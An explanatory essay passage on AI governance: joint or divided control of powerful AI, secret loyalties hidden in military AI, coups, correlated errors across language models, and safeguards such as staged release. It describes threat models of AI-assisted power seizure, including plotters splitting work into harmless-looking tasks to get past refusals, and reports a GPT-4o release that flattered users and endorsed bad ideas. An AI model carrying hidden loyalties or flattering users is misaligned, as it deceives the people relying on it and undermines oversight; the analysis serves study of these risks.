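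### Proposals to divide control

Several states could jointly control the most dangerous AI systems and decide on their use by majority vote. If each of five states independently had a 10% chance of supporting a harmful use, three or more would support it 0.9% of the time. The vote would block a good use equally rarely if each state independently had a 10% chance of opposing it.

The difficulty with joint control of AI is making the most powerful partner keep its promise. Davidson and colleagues cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a possible model. In it, the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But the Americans had the factories and the bombs, so Britain could not enforce its veto. Congress ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946, and Britain gave up the veto in 1948. Joint control would be more credible if each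 partner held some of the computers, or a digital key needed to run the system.

Within a country, Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers. Whether this helps depends on how much force a coup needs. Suppose four developers each supply a quarter of an army's AI, and each independently has a 5% chance of having hidden a secret loyalty in it. The chance that at least one has done so is 19%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. If a quarter of the army is enough to seize power, using four suppliers makes a coup more likely. If a coup needs three-quarters of the army, the chance falls to about 0.05%, even if the disloyal suppliers work together. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so using several suppliers protects against a coup only if the remaining units are ready to resist it.

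Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. A rule against inserting secret loyalties or evading security would be fairly easy to state. It is much harder to say what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each claim the other is breaking the law. And a plotter could divide the work into tasks that each look harmless.

Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup. Barak opposes giving AI the autonomy to prevent a power grab, partly because a system in a secret facility has too little information about the outside world to judge what is happening. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and citizens strong AI of their own to monitor the government. The two approaches are partly compatible, because an AI system could report certain requests to a body the law had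 named in advance, without deciding for itself what to leak. Human overseers would still need enough power to act on the warning.

Dangerous abilities need different treatment from ordinary ones. The table summarizes whom Davidson and colleagues would give access to each.

| Ability | Who should have access | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and strategy | The public, where this is safe | Stops one group from outmanoeuvring everyone else |
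| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, others later | Gives defenders time to fix flaws |
| AI research | Developers' employees and auditors | Lets more people look for secret loyalties |
| Weapons development | A few people, under several government bodies | Limits misuse without leaving one person in charge |

Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and governments would share computers and advanced models. It could not match the largest companies' budgets, as Konwinski accepts, but it could still be useful for independent checks, because finding a flaw in a model usually takes far less computing power than training one. Its members would have to decide which discoveries were too dangerous to publish, and one careless member could publish them anyway.

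Safety restrictions can strengthen the leading AI companies. Barak compares a pause in AI development with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which preserved the position of the states that had already tested nuclear weapons. A pause that applied only to the leaders would instead let others catch up. Governments that want both safety and dispersed power would therefore have to consider whom a limit covers as well as how strict it is.

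Making decisions expire could reduce the danger of lock-in, but only if someone other than the ruler decides whether to renew them. The 1933 law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament was due to lapse after four years, and his regime kept renewing it. A leader could keep renewing emergency powers over AI in the same way. A stronger safeguard would make the AI system stop working unless several bodies renewed its authorization, so that a leader who wanted to keep it would need their active consent. These bodies would still have to judge independently, which would be difficult if they all relied on the same AI for advice.

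## Shared AI models and faster coordination

Even if AI leaves many people in charge, they may take advice from the same few systems. If a hundred governments consult one AI model about a new chemical and it wrongly rates the chemical as safe, all of them may approve it, even though each decides separately. Using competing products might not help much, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

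### Why separate organizations choose the same system

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that organizations can each gain by adopting a more accurate algorithm and still make worse decisions overall. In their model, two firms rank the same job applicants, each using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that would give both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining applicant.

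Suppose two firms take turns hiring from three applicants, only one of whom is good. A recruiter ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, and an algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to come second or third. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good applicant unless the algorithm ranks that person last, so they succeed 85% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter, they succeed 88% of the time, because the second recruiter ranks the remaining applicants independently.

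Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the good applicant 42.5% of the time with the algorithm and 40.5% with its own recruiter. If its rival uses a recruiter, the figures are 50.5% and 44%. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance of getting the good applicant, down from 44% when both used recruiters. American seed companies were in a similar position when each saved labour by using Texas cytoplasm.

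The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the good applicant first more than 76% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared algorithms are less harmful than many people fear. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whichever algorithms the firms use, even if a single algorithm shuts someone out of every job, which is a common worry. Discrimination may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in ninety. And a single system could combine the judgments of many different algorithms, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a model of a hiring market.

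These are good arguments about hiring, where one applicant's loss is usually another's gain, but they are much less reassuring about drug approvals or military warnings, where a shared error can increase the total harm.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. For 349 models on another set of questions, most of which had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

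Shared training may not explain all of this agreement, since some wrong answers are tempting and people might choose them too. Whatever the cause, the agreement makes a second opinion less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

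Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models and collected 50 responses to each request. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, the average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river.

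*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores exaggerate the effect. Two responses to the same request typically score about 0.7 even if they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Some of the effect remained, however, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling images increased the measured variety but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

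The original study also had no human responses for comparison, and people have described time as a river since antiquity. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks in 2025 and found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. The similarity is therefore probably real but smaller than the first figures suggested.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

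In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two responses was better. The table gives results for 400 pairs of responses. Its fourth column shows how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as each group.

| AI judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
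| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They still shared fewer errors than the small models because they made fewer errors overall. Based on the table's figures, two of the small models would both be wrong about 16% of the time, compared with about 5% for two of these three.

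Hossain and colleagues did not find out why the strong models' errors were so correlated. Mistakes in the test could partly explain it. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to have made the same error.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' figure is partly due to unpredictable events, since even two perfect forecasters would make identical errors when something unlikely happened. But all three models also shared a bias toward expecting too many events to happen. Spiro found no sign that AI had influenced human forecasters on the same platform, although the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

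For civilization, the most important question is how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that comparing models two at a time can understate the risk that they all fail together.

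*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The two best models, Claude and Gemini, had nearly independent errors across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 among the weaker models. On balance, stronger models probably do share a larger proportion of their mistakes, but they make fewer mistakes, and the pattern varies with the task.

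### From test questions to real decisions

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen interviewees at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. The firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

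In a simulated stock market, correlation among AI traders became dangerous when they all received the same false information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first found that AI traders brought prices closer to a stock's true value, and more so as AI made up more of the market. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which said the stock was worth 25% to 30% less than it really was. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times their usual size. A real market would probably do better, because the simulated traders' models were copies of one another and had no other source of news.

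*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) considers a similar danger for ordinary investors, whose AI advisers may run on a few models and tell millions of clients to sell at once. Backup systems would not prevent this if they relied on the same model, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows mathematically.

The best real example of a shared failure involved ordinary security software. On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

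Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows systems were working again after six days and about 99% after ten. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the software as a precaution, but that setting did not cover the kind of update that failed. China largely escaped because few organizations there used CrowdStrike.

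The CrowdStrike failure was obvious because the computers stopped working. An AI model that gives plausible but wrong advice could mislead people for much longer. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT at the time. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its other tests looked good. It began to withdraw the update within days, after users complained.

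There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which many governments or companies made the same serious mistake because they relied on one AI model. This is only mildly reassuring, since a thousand organizations could each make a slightly worse decision because of the same model without anyone connecting the decisions.

Even a worldwide failure of this kind would not necessarily be irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone predicting a permanent catastrophe must also explain why attempts to intervene and recover would fail. People could switch off a faulty model and go back to older methods, as farmers went back to maize with normal cytoplasm. But recovery becomes harder if the people who knew the older methods have retired or the model's advice has already led to something nobody can undo.

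### Less time for harm to appear

Leaded petrol took about half a century to spread through most of the world. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in 2022. AI could also speed up the adoption of other inventions by helping people design them, build factories and write advertising in every language.

Suppose a product spreads at a steady rate and its harm first shows ten years after its launch. If worldwide adoption takes fifty years, a fifth of the world is using the product when the harm appears. If adoption takes two years, everyone has been using it for eight years by then, and no non-users remain for comparison.

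AI could help people discover some harms sooner. A system that searched medical records for unusual birth defects might have identified thalidomide's effects months earlier. But some harms, such as those from childhood lead exposure, take years to develop, and faster analysis cannot shorten that delay.

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, leaving months for decisions that used to take years. If so, many changes would overlap, and people could not tell which one had caused harm. Popper made this objection to redesigning a whole society at once, but it would then apply even if each change were modest.

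### Sharing warnings and stopping together

Faster communication can also help people prevent a shared mistake. 80,000 Hours describes AI tools that could check facts, forecast the effects of policies and search for agreements that negotiators have missed. Other tools could verify that each side was keeping its promises, or let governments check one another for specific dangers, such as a secret weapons programme, without revealing everything else. These tools would be most useful when several countries would each stop a dangerous project if they were sure the others would too.

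Whoever got the best forecasting and negotiating tools first could also use them to gain power over everyone else. If every government used the same tool to judge a threat, a false alarm would reach them all at once, and they would have no independent source to check it against.

AI tools might also make it harder for unpopular warnings to be heard. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, note that small, committed groups have often been the first to identify a danger, citing the geochemist Clair Patterson's campaign against lead pollution. An AI model trained on the scientific literature of the 1950s would probably have repeated Robert Kehoe's assurances about lead. Yang and Sandberg mention a proposal to reward people who predict correctly when the majority is wrong. AI developers could similarly test whether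 their models give weight to well-supported minority views.

Governments and companies have begun to make agreements about AI, but these contain few firm commitments. In November 2026 several countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, lists the countries as Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. In the text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories acknowledge that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

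Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement was too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Shared alerts could still be useful, since even a small group can warn its members. Stopping development together would be a weakest-link problem, because one leading developer that continued could undo everyone else's restraint.

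After a summit with China in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could prevent confusion like that aboard the Soviet submarines in 1962.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement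 released after the talks included this. The two governments have not announced any limit on AI development, any conditions under which both would stop, or any way for each to check that the other had stopped.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Having different bodies use different models may preserve less independence than it seems to. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked pairs of open-weight models to judge the same claims and read the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When judgments were read by another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

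If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is p² + ρp(1 − p). Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both accept a false claim from about 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to about 2%. Governments therefore should not adopt much worse models just for variety.

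Weaker models can still provide useful warnings. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the independent information. A regulator could treat disagreement among the models as a reason to investigate, rather than deciding by majority vote. This would produce many false alarms, because the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Separate evidence would probably help more than separate models. One agency could rely on laboratory tests and another on reports from users, and both could have people judge some cases without seeing the AI's answer. The agencies would then pay twice for much of the work.

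Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a fault can reach. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the computers that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun to stagger such updates. Staging delays an update, which can be serious when the update protects computers against an attack already under way. Staged release also works only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. A pause of a few hours would have been long enough to catch the CrowdStrike fault, but not to show that a tutoring system was gradually weakening children's ability to reason.

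To detect slow harms, people need comparison groups that go without the new system for years. These groups have to be large if the harm is rare. Suppose an illness normally affects one person in 1,000, and a new product doubles the risk. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers would expect one case among non-users and two among users, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 in each group, they would expect 100 cases among non-users and 200 among users, which is very unlikely to be chance.

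The main drawback is that people in the comparison group miss any benefits. Withholding a proven medical treatment to keep a comparison group would be wrong, but withholding an AI system is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether it helps. It may also be hard to stop people in the group from using AI on their own phones. The group must also resemble the users, and the polio switch left no such group.

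Waiting periods make the most sense before steps that nobody can reverse. Suppose such a step would bring one unit of benefit a year but has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause 1,000 units of harm. Waiting a year gives up about one unit of benefit. If researchers have an even chance of finding the flaw in that year, waiting prevents an expected loss of 5 units and is worthwhile. If their chance is only one in twenty, it prevents an expected loss of half a unit, which is less than the benefit given up. A government that imposes a delay therefore also needs to pay people to look for problems, and it needs to decide in advance which findings would lead it to cancel the step.

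Delay also puts those who wait at a competitive disadvantage, and if only cautious countries wait, the unilateralist's curse still applies. A waiting period for steps with worldwide consequences would therefore have to bind every government and company able to take them, and each would need some way to verify that the others were complying.
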